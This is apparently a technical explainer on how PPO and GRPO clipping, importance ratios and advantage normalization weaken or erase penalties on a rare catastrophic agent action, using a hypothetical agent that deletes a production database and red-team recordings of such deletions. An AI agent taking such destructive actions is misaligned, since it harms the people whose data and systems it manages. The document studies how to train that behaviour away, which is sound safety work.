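*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, or ABC-GRPO (Liu and Chen, 2026), clips the ratio and then multiplies it by the advantage, without PPO's outer min. Liu and Chen set all four of its limits at 20%. For a negative example, this is the same as dual-clip PPO with c = 1.2, so the gradient is zero for any ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2. Each token's gradient is therefore at most 1.2 times the largest advantage times the largest gradient of log π. ABC-GRPO also removes the gradient for positive examples with a ratio below 0.8, while PPO keeps it.

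| Weight on a negative example | ρ = 0.000002 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.000002 | 1 | 200 |
| Multiplier truncated at 3 | 0.000002 | 1 | 3 |
| PPO | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| Dual-clip PPO, c = 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ABC-GRPO | 0 | 1 | 0 |

There is decent evidence that the uncapped case causes problems in practice. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on mathematics problems. GRPO collapsed partway through training both with and without its standard clip, but a version with dual clip at 3 stayed stable. They also warn that dual clip can frequently produce zero gradients when advantages are negative, which makes learning from those examples ineffective. In Liu and Chen's tests on three sets of competition problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 20.7% with ABC-GRPO and 17.5% with GRPO. The share of problems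 it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 53.3% to 49.7% under GRPO and rose to 55.3% under ABC-GRPO.

In at least one comparison, training collapsed earlier with truncated ratios than with untruncated ones. That comparison, in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. The researchers suspect that truncation mostly affects unlikely tokens, whose ratios vary most. All of these experiments used the model's own recent answers, in which a ratio of 200 would be unusual.

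For a developer, losing the gradient at high ratios is less worrying than losing it on d. If an agent takes a harmful action in a fifth of its attempts, ordinary on-policy training will find it quickly. The lost gradient at high ratios therefore matters mainly when training uses only recordings.

### Which policy goes in the denominator

So far the ratio's denominator has been μ(d), the probability that the recorded model gave to the deletion. Many training programs use a different denominator, which changes the result completely.

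A common alternative is to recompute the ratio's denominator. Before the first update on a batch, the trainer runs the current model over every recorded token and stores its probabilities as the "old policy". For d this gives 0.000001 / 0.000001 = 1, so the first update has full strength. With a step size of 1, as before, that update cuts π(d) to about a fifth of its value. The ratio is then about 0.2, and clipping zeroes the record's gradient for the rest of the batch.

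In the next batch, the trainer recomputes the denominator and the ratio starts at 1 again. With smaller steps, the clip lets π(d) fall by about 20% per batch, or somewhat more, because it blocks the next update without undoing the last one. Liu and colleagues prove that a PPO update made exactly at the edge of the range carries the ratio beyond it, and they note that the optimizer's momentum and updates on other examples can push it further. If every batch contained d and lowered π(d) by exactly 20%, the probability would fall from one in a million to one in a billion after 31 batches. With very small learning rates, the updates in one batch may not add up to 20%, in which case the clip never acts on d.

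When the ratio's denominator is recomputed under the current policy, PPO applies a full-strength update to the negative example. The clip slows the fall in the example's probability within a batch, but the probability can keep falling from one batch to the next. The average gradient also no longer equals the on-policy gradient, because μ has been replaced in the denominator.

The third option, the decoupled objective, uses both policies. Qi and colleagues credit it to Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2022). It clips the ratio between the current policy and the recomputed old one, then multiplies the result by a separate behavior weight, the old policy's probability divided by μ's. For d, the first ratio starts at 1, so the clip doesn't remove the record's gradient, but the behavior weight is 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002, which makes that gradient negligible. Multiplying the two ratios gives π(d)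 / μ(d), the same importance ratio as before.

| Denominator | Ratio that PPO clips | Weight on d at the first update | Weight after π(d) has fallen by more than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True μ | 0.000002 | 0 | 0 |
| Recomputed old policy | 1 | 1 | 0 until the next batch |
| Decoupled | 1 | 0.000002 | 0 until the next batch |

Clipping's effect on a recorded deletion can depend on how the training library computes the old probabilities, a setting that developers chose for other reasons. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe in verl, a common open-source training library. The recipe recomputes the old probabilities with the training software because the separate software that generates responses gives slightly different numbers. If a developer inserted a recorded deletion into a batch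 before that step, the recipe would treat it like the agent's own output, and its ratio would start at 1.

Some setups save time by reusing the probabilities stored when the response was generated. For a deletion recorded from another model, these would be μ's probabilities, and PPO would silence the record immediately. A human tester's edit has no stored probabilities. Other setups recompute the probabilities and then add a truncated weight to correct for the difference between the two programs, which would bring back the factor of 0.000002. A developer should check the ratios on the inserted tokens before drawing conclusions from such a run.

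Qi and colleagues advise against the recomputed denominator. In their tests, methods that measured the policy's movement from the recomputed policy collapsed, and so did a stable method when they changed only its denominator. They add that skipping the recomputation would cut training costs by about a quarter. However, Zhang and colleagues recomputed the denominator in their GRPO runs with several updates per batch, which stayed stable for up to 800 steps. In both cases, the data came from a recent copy of the model being trained. Keeping μ in the denominator may well be right for such data, but it gives d no gradient.

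### Clipping a tool call token by token

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage but clips each token separately. In a recorded tool call, this can remove the penalty from the dangerous word while leaving it on the harmless ones.

In this example, the agent usually goes straight to its database tool, and the recorded model differs from it only in the choice of verb. The table shows the direct push on each token's own logit for an advantage of −1, with μ in the denominator of the importance ratio. As before, a token's own logit moves in proportion to 1 − π.

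| Token | π | μ | Ratio | Push with PPO | Push with no ratio and no clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the call | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Name of the database tool | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| "delete" | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0 | about −1 |
| "production" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| End of the call | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The largest gradient that PPO leaves is on the name of the database tool, which the agent also needs for inspecting data and making backups. If training halved the probability of that name, the agent would delete data half as often, but it would also use the tool half as often for everything else. The probability of "delete" after the agent has opened the tool would change only through generalization. The training logs would still show a nonzero gradient for the negative example, which would make it look as if the agent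 were learning not to delete data.

The pushes on near-certain tokens are small, but Zhang and colleagues suggest two ways they may still do damage. First, Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size, so even the probability of a nearly certain token can move. Second, a penalty on the whole response also applies to tokens that were correct in context, which can erode the model's existing skills.

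YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) report supporting evidence in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, restricting the loss to one group of tokens at a time. They counted a token as likely if its probability was at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. When they penalized only the likely tokens in below-average answers, training collapsed and the model produced increasingly random text. Penalizing only the unlikely ones often improved scores at first, but training collapsed later and the text became confident and repetitive. By this definition, the tool's name is a likely token and "delete" is an unlikely one. PPO with μ in the denominator therefore keeps the penalty on likely tokens, which did damage sooner, and drops the penalty on unlikely tokens, which often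 helped for a while. This evidence is only suggestive for tool calls, because the experiment used mathematics problems.

In another run, YSS and colleagues tightened the lower clip limit, which removed more of the negative tokens that had moved far from the old policy, but training still collapsed.

Recomputing the denominator fixes the first update, because every token, including "delete", then starts with a ratio of 1. After that, "delete" reaches the clip limit first. If the trainer adjusts each token's logits separately by equal steps, the log-probability of "delete" falls at least five times as fast as that of the tool's name. So in later updates on the same batch, PPO may again penalize only the harmless tokens.

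Clipping whole responses removes the misplaced penalty along with the useful one. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, takes the geometric mean of a response's token ratios and clips it to a narrow range. In Liu and Chen's comparison, the limit was 0.0004. If "delete" had a ratio of 0.000002 and every other token had a ratio of 1, GSPO would drop the response if it were shorter than about 33,000 tokens.

### Removing the clip and the ratio separately

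In PPO the ratio multiplies the gradient and determines when the clip applies. Zhang and colleagues removed each of these effects from GRPO in turn. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, with two updates per batch.

Removing the multiplier but keeping the clip made almost no difference to stability. Removing the clip made training unstable, with or without the multiplier. The table shows these results alongside the weight each version would give to d with μ in the denominator.

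| Version of GRPO | Weight on d | Countdown training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier and clip | 0 | stable |
| Clip only | 0 | stable |
| Multiplier only | 0.000002 | unstable |
| Neither | 1 | unstable |

The only version that gives d a useful gradient is therefore one of the two that failed, though this drawback depends on the details of the algorithm. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the spread of the group's rewards, removing the clip barely changed the final reward, which after 300 steps was 0.73 without the clip and 0.74 with it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because Dr. GRPO makes smaller updates. They found that the multiplier was also unnecessary in Dr. GRPO, GSPO and DAPO, another variant of GRPO.

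The clip also does nothing if the trainer recomputes the denominator and makes only one update per batch. The current and old policies are then identical, so every ratio is 1, and the trainer is done with the batch before any ratio can change. Every batch that contains d therefore gives it a full-strength update, without even the limit of about 20% per batch. In this setting, GRPO's reward on Countdown rose at first and then collapsed within 800 steps. With a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, a crash still came around step 900.

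Zhang and colleagues propose Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), which needs neither the ratio nor μ. It computes a response's average log-probability per token under the current policy and drops the response if this average is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. All other responses get a full-strength update. LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch, and with 16 updates per batch it ended with a reward of 0.76, against 0.66 for GRPO. When the gate dropped only rewarded responses and kept the punished ones, training collapsed. In these runs, then, the harmful penalties were those on responses the model was already likely to write.

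This is encouraging for d, since LGPO drops likely responses and keeps unlikely ones. A 20-token call in which "delete" has a probability of 0.000001 and every other token 0.99 has an average log-probability of about −0.7, so LGPO would penalize it at full strength. But the gate uses the average over the whole response. If the same word appeared in a 1,000-token trajectory whose other tokens each had a probability of 0.95, the average would be about −0.065, and LGPO would drop the whole trajectory, including the deletion. A developer could avoid this by trimming the record to the dangerous call.

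The experiments provide little evidence about whether repeated full-strength penalties on such records are safe, because the model's own answers rarely contain such unlikely tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested models of at most 3 billion parameters and expect LGPO to perform worse as the data move further from the current policy.

### Trust regions based on probability mass

The importance ratio measures relative change, so PPO stops penalizing unlikely tokens after a much smaller absolute drop in probability than it allows for likely ones. If training lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO continues the penalty. If training lowers it from 0.000001 to 0.00000079, the ratio is 0.79 and PPO stops, although the first drop is about 900,000 times as large. Qi and colleagues found that most tokens that PPO clipped in training had probabilities below 0.15.

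They then removed the clip for tokens to which μ gave a probability below 0.1, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned mathematics considerably faster. Removing only the lower limit, which lets penalties on unlikely tokens take effect, made learning much faster at first, but performance later dropped as the model's outputs lost variety. Removing only the upper limit brought little gain, and removing both worked best. These results are the most direct evidence that the clip discards useful negative signal. The exemption would not help d, though, because the recorded model chose deletion half the time, which is above the 0.1 threshold, so d would remain clipped.

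The paper's own method, DPPO, replaces the limit on the ratio with a limit on the distance between the two policies. In its simplest version, the distance is the difference between the probabilities the two policies give the recorded token, |μ(a) − π(a)|. DPPO drops a negative example if its ratio is below 1 and this distance exceeds a threshold δ. It still weights the remaining examples by their ratios. DPPO learned faster and more stably than the GRPO and truncated-ratio baselines in five larger mathematics experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters.

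For d, the distance is 0.5 − 0.000001 = 0.499999, just under the maximum of 0.5 for an action that the recorded model takes half the time. If the threshold is below that distance, DPPO gives d a gradient of zero, as PPO does. If the threshold is higher, DPPO gives d a weight of 0.000002.

Qi and colleagues have a good reason to block such large gaps. In training with ratios but no clip, they prevented collapse by dropping only the negative examples whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since the model generated them. These were at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. They suggest that penalizing a token to which the model assigns high probability can damage what it has learned. A recorded deletion has nearly the same gap, but this explanation doesn't apply because the current policy never assigned it high probability.

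*TROLL* (2025) builds the limit into the policy. For each token, it replaces the new distribution with the closest one within a set distance of the old distribution. With foreign data, the old distribution has to come from an earlier copy of the agent. If a developer used the red team's model instead, the method would pull the agent towards a model that deletes the database half the time.

Centering DPPO on a recomputed copy of the agent would also keep any practical threshold from blocking the penalty on d. The copy gives d a probability of one in a million, so π(d) can fall by at most that much. The weight would start at 1, shrink in proportion to π(d) during the batch, and return to 1 in the next. But in tests by Qi and colleagues, this choice of reference policy made training collapse.

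## When a tiny weight is the correct weight

Importance weighting shrinks d's gradient to nearly zero, and PPO's clip removes it entirely. This is a problem only if d's gradient should be larger, and it often shouldn't be when the goal is a good average result.

### Probability times cost

Suppose a deletion costs C, so its reward is −C, and the safe actions have a reward of 0. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to d's logit is

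−C × π(d) × (1 − π(d)).

Since 1 − π(d) is almost exactly 1, this is approximately the negative of the expected penalty for deletions per attempt, or −0.000001 when C = 1. Importance weighting gives the exact value on average, and PPO gives zero, which is off by only 0.000001.

A tiny weight on a disastrous mistake can be right when a milder mistake is common enough to do more harm in total. In about a tenth of its attempts, the agent makes a backup and stops without repairing the fault in the database. Suppose the penalty for this is 0.01, so that one deletion is as bad as a hundred unrepaired faults. In a million attempts, the agent deletes the database about once, for a penalty of 1, and leaves the fault unrepaired about 100,000 times, for a total penalty of 1,000. The gradient of the expected reward pushes down the logit of the backup option about 900 times as hard as that of d. A developer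 who thinks these penalties are right should want training to concentrate on the unrepaired faults.

Most developers would say that losing a production database is far worse than leaving a hundred faults unrepaired. In that case, the penalty of 1 for losing the database is too small, and the importance ratio is correct.

### A deletion that costs a million

With C = 1,000,000, the expected penalty from deletions is 1 per attempt. The importance ratio is still 0.000002, but it now multiplies an advantage of about −1,000,000, so each record of d pushes d's logit down by 2. Half the records contain d, so the average push is −1. With a step size of 1, one update cuts π(d) to about a fifth, as a full-strength update did in the earlier example. After roughly 500 to 1,000 updates, π(d) would be down to one in a billion, whereas with a penalty of 1, halving it took about 640,000 updates.

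On-policy training has the same average gradient but almost never gets to see it. The table compares three ways of estimating the expected cost.

| Source of the data | Contribution of each sample | Mean | Variance | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 1,000,000 once in a million attempts, otherwise 0 | 1 | about 1,000,000 | about 100 million |
| Red team that deletes half the time | 2 in half the records, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
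| Red team that always deletes | 1 in every record | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The figure of 100 million comes from a formula in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Estimating a probability p with relative error e takes about (1 − p) / (p e²) samples. The paper also gives the sampler with the lowest variance, which draws only failures, each in proportion to its probability under the policy being tested. The last row of the table is that sampler for a single kind of failure.

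For one known tool call, a developer doesn't need to sample, because the model's output gives π(d) directly. Sampling is useful when there are many ways to destroy a database, but only if the red team produces each kind of deletion the agent might, at least some of the time. If all the records show a call to the cloud provider, they can't be used to estimate how likely the agent is to drop the tables in a migration script.

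V-trace's policy update also gives d a push of −2, since its caps don't affect small ratios. In the earlier three-step episode, the step that opened the credentials file would also get a push of −2. But writing the report, which has a ratio of 1, would at first get a push of −1,000,000, unless the grader assigns the penalty at the moment of deletion.

Increasing the penalty for d doesn't affect when PPO clips, so the gradient for d is still zero with μ in the denominator. If the denominator is recomputed, the ratio starts at 1 and each record pushes d's logit down by a million, which makes the average push 500,000 times too strong. Using the true penalty helps only if the importance ratio scales it down.

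### How training pipelines erase the cost

Even without PPO's clip, a cost of 1,000,000 rarely survives the processing that rewards go through before they reach the gradient. Standard GRPO, for example, divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one of G attempts has a reward of −C and the rest have 0. The mean is −C/G, so the failure lies C(G − 1)/G below it. The standard deviation is C√(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other cancels C, and the failure's advantage is

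−√(G − 1).

In a group of eight, a single failure gets an advantage of about −2.6, whether it deleted a database or left out a comma. Programs that divide by G − 1 when they compute the variance get −2.5. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts per group, only the sign of the difference in reward remains.

Larger groups raise this ceiling slowly. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the total weight that various methods give to failures when a fraction p of attempts succeeds. For GRPO it is √(p(1 − p)), and for Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, it is p(1 − p). If one attempt in a million fails, these weights are about 0.001 and 0.000001. So even with unlimited attempts per group, GRPO would treat a deletion as if its harm were about 1,000. That is too much if the true harm is 1 and far too little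 if it is 1,000,000.

The same division inflates trivial differences. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a film recommender whose reward could depend on how many people had suggested a title. If only one list in a group scored at all, a title suggested by one person in 40 earned the same advantage as a title suggested by all 40. They call this a worst case, and a run with such rewards trained normally once they controlled list length. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small bonus on top of the task reward. In groups where every attempt failed the task, normalization scaled the bonus up to advantages of 5 to 9.

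A large penalty can also make every other difference in its group negligible. If one attempt deletes the database and gets a penalty of 1,000,000, while the others differ only in whether they earned a reward of 1 for repairing the fault, normalization shrinks that difference to about 0.000003. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. When a trainer adds rewards and penalties together before normalizing, they share one standard deviation, so changing the weight on one penalty also changes the influence of everything else. The paper instead normalizes each component separately and then combines the results with the chosen weights, so the repair still affects the advantages when another attempt deletes the database. But the weights add up to 1, so a deletion in a group of eight still can't have an advantage below about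 −2.6.

Adding more copies of the recorded deletion helps less than one might expect. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives what happens when a trainer appends k samples with zero reward to a group of G correct ones. Each added sample gets an advantage of

−√(G(G + k − 1) / (k(G + k))).

With seven correct attempts, a single added failure gets an advantage of about −2.5, and seven added failures get about −0.96 each. Adding seven failures instead of one therefore makes the total penalty only 2.7 times as large. More copies also raise the advantage of the correct attempts, but the paper reports that a larger advantage didn't improve performance.

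Skipping the division by the standard deviation preserves the size of the penalty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this division changes the objective, while subtracting the mean does not. But if a recorded deletion is grouped with seven of the agent's own safe attempts, the mean is −125,000, and each safe attempt gets an advantage of +125,000. The effects of these advantages cancel out over many groups, because the record doesn't affect which actions the agent samples, but in any one batch they would outweigh the rest of the data. A developer can avoid this by leaving the record out of the mean.

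Reward clipping removes the extra penalty more directly. If a trainer limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the reward for a deletion returns to −1. Applying the same limit to the product of ratio and advantage would halve the signal, from −2 to −1. The table shows how much each record of d pushes its own logit, with μ in the denominator and groups of eight.

| Processing | C = 1 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
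| Importance weighting alone | −0.000002 | −2 |
| Subtract the group mean | −0.00000175 | −1.75 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | −0.0000053 | −0.0000053 |
| Limit rewards to between −1 and 1 | −0.000002 | −0.000002 |
| PPO's clip | 0 | 0 |

Gradient-norm clipping, which shrinks the whole update if it exceeds a fixed size, mainly harms on-policy training. There, the penalty for deletions appears as one enormous gradient in a million attempts, and clipping shrinks it to the size of an ordinary update. Adam has a similar effect because the sudden gradient inflates the average that Adam divides by. The red team's records provide the same total penalty in contributions of −2, which are small enough to pass through almost intact. Low variance therefore speeds up learning and also determines whether the penalty reaches the model at all.

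### Rare events in the environment

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) used importance sampling to estimate how well a fixed policy performs when a rare event can do serious damage. The simulator could raise the event's probability from its natural value ε to a higher value ε′. To correct for this, the method multiplied what the learner observed by ε/ε′ after an event and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε′) otherwise. It adjusted ε′ during learning so that the event's frequency roughly matched its share of the total value. The paper explicitly excluded events that are infrequent but barely affect that value, for which a tiny weight does no harm.

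One test used small random worlds in which the event had a probability of 0.001 and a reward of about 10,000, compared with about 1 for an ordinary step. As in the deletion example, the size of the reward made up for the low probability. Standard learning ran for 2,300 times as many steps as the new method and still had larger errors. In another test, the policy managed a telecommunications network between ten cities. Each link normally failed about once in four years, and the new method raised the rate to about once in 54 days. The new method's estimates settled quickly, while those of standard learning were noisy and took much longer to reach the same value.

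*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from judging a fixed policy to learning a better one. Its learner decided which server should run a mobile user's service and whether to store a backup on another server. Servers failed with probability 0.01. A failure without a usable backup cost 4,000 or 15,000, depending on the experiment, while ordinary delays cost between 2 and 10. When trained with oversampled failures and corrected weights, the learner placed backups. Its storage costs were higher in normal times, but its average cost was lower. Learners that saw failures at the natural rate did worse, even when they could make backups. This comparison is somewhat weak because Siew and colleagues report that these learners ended up with uniform or random policies, so they may have needed more training.

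In both papers, the rare event happens in the environment, and the agent's actions don't affect its probability. This makes the problem easier in two ways. First, the event's natural probability stays the same during training, so its weight doesn't shrink as the agent improves, whereas with d, every successful update reduces the weight of the next one. Second, the actions the agent has to learn, such as making a backup, can be common. If an agent chose those actions itself and only the server failure was artificial, the ratio between the current and old policies would start at 1, so PPO would keep the gradient. This evidence therefore supports oversampling rare disasters and correcting for it, but neither paper tested this on an action the learner almost never takes.

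### Should the signal be stronger than expected return requires?

The calculation so far assumes that the developer can assign a number to the harm of a deletion. The gradient is proportional to that number, but nobody knows whether losing a customer's production database is a thousand or a million times as bad as an unrepaired fault. Siew and colleagues add that people can agree on how bad a failure would be and still differ in how much they would give up to prepare for it. Expected return doesn't capture this difference, so Siew and colleagues let each user choose a mixture of a cautious policy and a risk-taking one.

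A developer may find it easier to name an acceptable probability of a violation than a penalty for it. In the method of Girgis and colleagues, the user sets a target rate for each kind of violation, and the training program raises the penalty for a violation while its measured rate is above the target. In their simplest experiment, an agent crossed a grid with patches of lava, and the target for stepping on lava was 1%. For a target of one in a billion, batches of the agent's own attempts would be useless, because nearly all would contain no violations and the penalty would fall. The red team's records could supply an estimate, because their average importance-weighted rate of deletion is one in a million. But the program changes the penalty in proportion to the gap between the measured rate and the target, so the penalty would hardly change unless the developer rescaled that gap.

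Another reason to want a stronger signal is that the agent may be more dangerous in deployment than in the recorded situation. Suppose it usually deletes the database with probability one in a million, but does so 1% of the time after a particular error message, which appears in one task out of a thousand. That message would then cause about ten times as many deletions as everything else. The importance ratio corrects for differences in how likely an action is, but not in how often a situation occurs. If the developer knew about the error message, a few hundred attempts with it would probably produce some deletions, and on-policy training could penalize them. A stronger penalty in the recorded situation makes sense only if the developer can't find the dangerous situations and the penalty carries over to them.

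Later training can also make d more likely again, as in the drift that Lipton and colleagues observed. A lower probability provides a margin of safety. If later training raises the logit of d by 7 relative to the others, a probability of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand, but one in a billion becomes only about one in a million. The margin matters less as long as the record stays in the training data with its true cost, because the importance ratio grows with π(d). At a probability of one in a thousand, each record would push the logit of d down by about 2,000. The margin matters most when someone else does the later training and doesn't have the record. The agent's own attempts are unlikely to replace the record, because groups with both safe and unsafe responses become rarer as a model behaves more consistently, as *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*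 (2026) points out.

But there may be no measurable risk left to remove. Confirming a failure probability of one in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion samples, according to Corso and colleagues' formula. A developer can read the probability of one particular call directly from the model, but lowering it doesn't prove that the agent has become less likely to delete databases in other ways.

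A stronger penalty can also damage safe behavior, and the expected loss from deletions limits how much damage is worth accepting. Suppose the penalty makes the agent fail one extra task in 10,000, and each failure is a loss of 1. The penalty then adds an expected loss of 0.0001 per attempt. Suppose also that the agent would otherwise make a deletion once in a million attempts. If each deletion is a loss of 1, eliminating deletions would prevent only a hundredth of the loss that the penalty adds. If each deletion is a loss of 1,000,000, it would prevent 10,000 times the loss that the penalty adds.

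Such damage is a real risk. Decugis and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems and varied the weight on failed attempts. When failures outweighed successes, the models improved quickly at first, but their reward later declined and their answers became less diverse. The changes to the output weights also stayed concentrated in a single direction. Decugis and colleagues think this concentration arose because failed programs vary so much that most of their training signal cancels out. Recorded deletions are more alike, so the explanation may not apply to them. For agents that use tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes GRPO's collapses to a process in which the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses stagnate or fall.

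Training without an importance ratio implicitly sets a penalty. A full-strength update with an advantage of −1 pushes d down as hard as importance weighting would if the penalty for a deletion were 500,000. This is reasonable if the developer considers a database that valuable. But once π(d) has fallen to one in a billion, the same update implies a penalty of 500 million, and the implied penalty keeps rising as training lowers π(d) further.

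## Negative updates without an importance ratio

Without the importance ratio, each record of d moves the model's parameters in the direction A ∇log π(d), with a weight of 1 however unlikely d becomes. When A = −1, training minimizes log π(d). This restores the lost penalty, but the loss now has no lower bound, and most of the visible change is in the agent's safe actions.

### Three problems that go by the name "explosion"

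Training can "explode" in three quite different ways, and only one of them applies to a full-strength penalty on d.

| Problem | Quantity that grows | Value for d at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Large importance ratio | π(a) / μ(a) | no ratio in the update |
| Loss without a lower bound | size of log π(d) | −13.8 now, −20.7 at one in a billion |
| Large gradient | length of ∇log π(d) | 1.24 now, never above 1.41 |

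A large importance ratio can make one record count hundreds of times, as with the inspection record whose ratio was 200. Dropping the ratio solves this problem but leaves the loss without a lower bound. Each time π(d) falls by a factor of a thousand, log π(d) falls by another 6.9, so training can always lower the loss by making d rarer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, point out that such a loss also gives the model no target, only something to avoid. A developer therefore can't tell from the loss curve when to stop.

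The gradient stays bounded. Its squared length with respect to the logits is

(1 − π(d))² + Σ π(b)², with the sum running over the safe actions b.

In the running example, the squared length is about 1 + 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 1.54, so the length is about 1.24. It would reach its maximum of √2, about 1.41, if a single safe action had all the remaining probability. For other advantages, the bound is √2 |A|.

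Gradients do grow for Gaussian policies, which choose continuous actions such as a steering angle. If the standard deviation is 1, the size of the gradient equals the distance between the policy's mean and the punished action. Each penalty moves the mean further away, which makes the next penalty stronger. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by 10% per update and is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 updates. In a small simulated task, Huo and colleagues found that removing or capping the penalties on distant actions prevented collapse, while removing the penalties on nearby ones made little difference. Language models use a softmax, whose gradient can't grow like this, so the result is weak evidence about how a penalty on d would affect them.

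### How the penalty changes the safe actions

One update with a step size of 1 lowers the logit of d by about 1 and raises the others by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows what happens if the trainer repeats the update and nothing else counteracts it.

| Updates | Ask for confirmation | Inspect the data | Make a backup and stop | Deletions per billion decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 1,000 |
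| 1 | 79.9% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 208 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 38 |
| 3 | 94.7% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 6 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.9 |

After four updates, the probability of deletion is below one in a billion, but the agent almost always asks for confirmation. None of the records contain evidence on whether asking is better than inspecting.

In the first update, the probability of d falls by 0.0000008, while the probability of asking rises by 0.099. Nearly all of that gain comes from the other two safe actions. This happens because log π(d) is the logit of d minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Training can lower log π(d) by reducing the logit of d or by increasing the denominator, and the easiest way to increase the denominator is to raise the logit of the most likely action. Lowering only the logit of d, by 1.57, would have made deletion just as rare without changing the relative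 probabilities of the safe actions, but the gradient doesn't point in that direction.

Punishing the most likely action has the opposite effect. If the trainer applied one full-strength penalty to asking for confirmation, the probabilities of the three safe actions would move to about 59%, 28% and 13%. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the same distinction in language models trained with GRPO. Punishing the top next-token candidate can spread probability out, whereas punishing a lower-ranked one raises the top candidate's probability most. A catastrophic action that the agent almost never takes is an extreme case of a low-ranked candidate.

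The importance ratio suppresses this side effect along with the penalty. Peng and colleagues show that when a trainer lowers a token's probability directly, the push on every other logit includes the punished token's own probability as a factor. Dividing by μ(d) gives a push on "ask for confirmation" of 0.000001 × 0.7 / 0.5, or 0.0000014, compared with 0.7 without the ratio.

### Repeated penalties don't weaken

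The earlier result of Huo and colleagues, that reusing a negative example never weakens its gradient, comes with a lower bound on how fast the action becomes rare. They define remoteness as −log π(a). If A is negative, every update satisfies

new remoteness ≥ old remoteness + η × |A| × R,

where η is the step size and R is the squared length of the gradient. In the running example the bound is 1.54. The first update actually raises the remoteness of d by 1.57, from 13.82 to 15.38, and R itself rises from 1.54 to 1.66.

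For rewarded examples, by contrast, each update makes the action more likely and the next update no stronger, as long as the steps are small enough. On a fixed dataset, the policy's response to a rewarded action therefore fades as it learns the action, while its response to a punished action does not. These results concern a policy whose logits the trainer adjusts directly. In a real network, the parameters also affect many other predictions.

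Huo and colleagues also derive how fast the probability falls. With four options and small steps, each unit of penalty lowers the log-odds of the punished action by at most 2, and by at least about 1.33 once the action is rare. The probability of d then shrinks by a factor of roughly 4 to 7 per unit, so it decays exponentially. With importance weighting and a penalty of 1, it would take at least roughly 250 million updates on records of d to go from one in a million to one in a billion. Their proposed taper is between these extremes and makes the probability fall polynomially.

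### How many rewarded examples it takes to hold the policy in place

Real training data also contain rewarded actions, which pull the policy back. The outcome depends on the balance between p, the average positive advantage, and q, the average size of the negative advantages. Both averages cover all records and count those of the opposite sign as zero, so p and q depend on how common each kind of record is as well as how large its advantages are.

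For a softmax policy, let m₊ be the distribution of actions in the rewarded records, weighted by advantage, and m₋ the same for the punished records. If q is smaller than p, the policy settles at

m* = m₊ + [q / (p − q)] × (m₊ − m₋),

provided that every probability in m* is above zero. Training on rewards alone would lead to m₊, and the penalties push the policy past that point, away from m₋.

Suppose an agent chooses whether to inspect the data, and it inspects in 40% of the rewarded records and 60% of the punished ones. Without penalties, the policy settles at inspecting 40% of the time. If q is half of p, it settles at 20%. If q is two thirds of p, the formula gives 0%. A softmax can approach 0% but never reach it, so the logits keep moving apart.

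| Balance | What happens to the policy |
|---|---|
| q = 0 | It settles at m₊, if m₊ gives every action some probability |
| 0 < q < p | It settles at m*, or keeps drifting if m* is not attainable |
| q = p | It drifts forever, unless m₊ and m₋ are the same |
| q > p | Any balance point is unstable, so small deviations from it grow |

Huo and colleagues prove that when q is greater than p, the logits of a softmax policy eventually leave every bounded region, unless training starts exactly at the balance point. The policy then repeatedly assigns near-zero probability to at least one action, though the gradient stays bounded.

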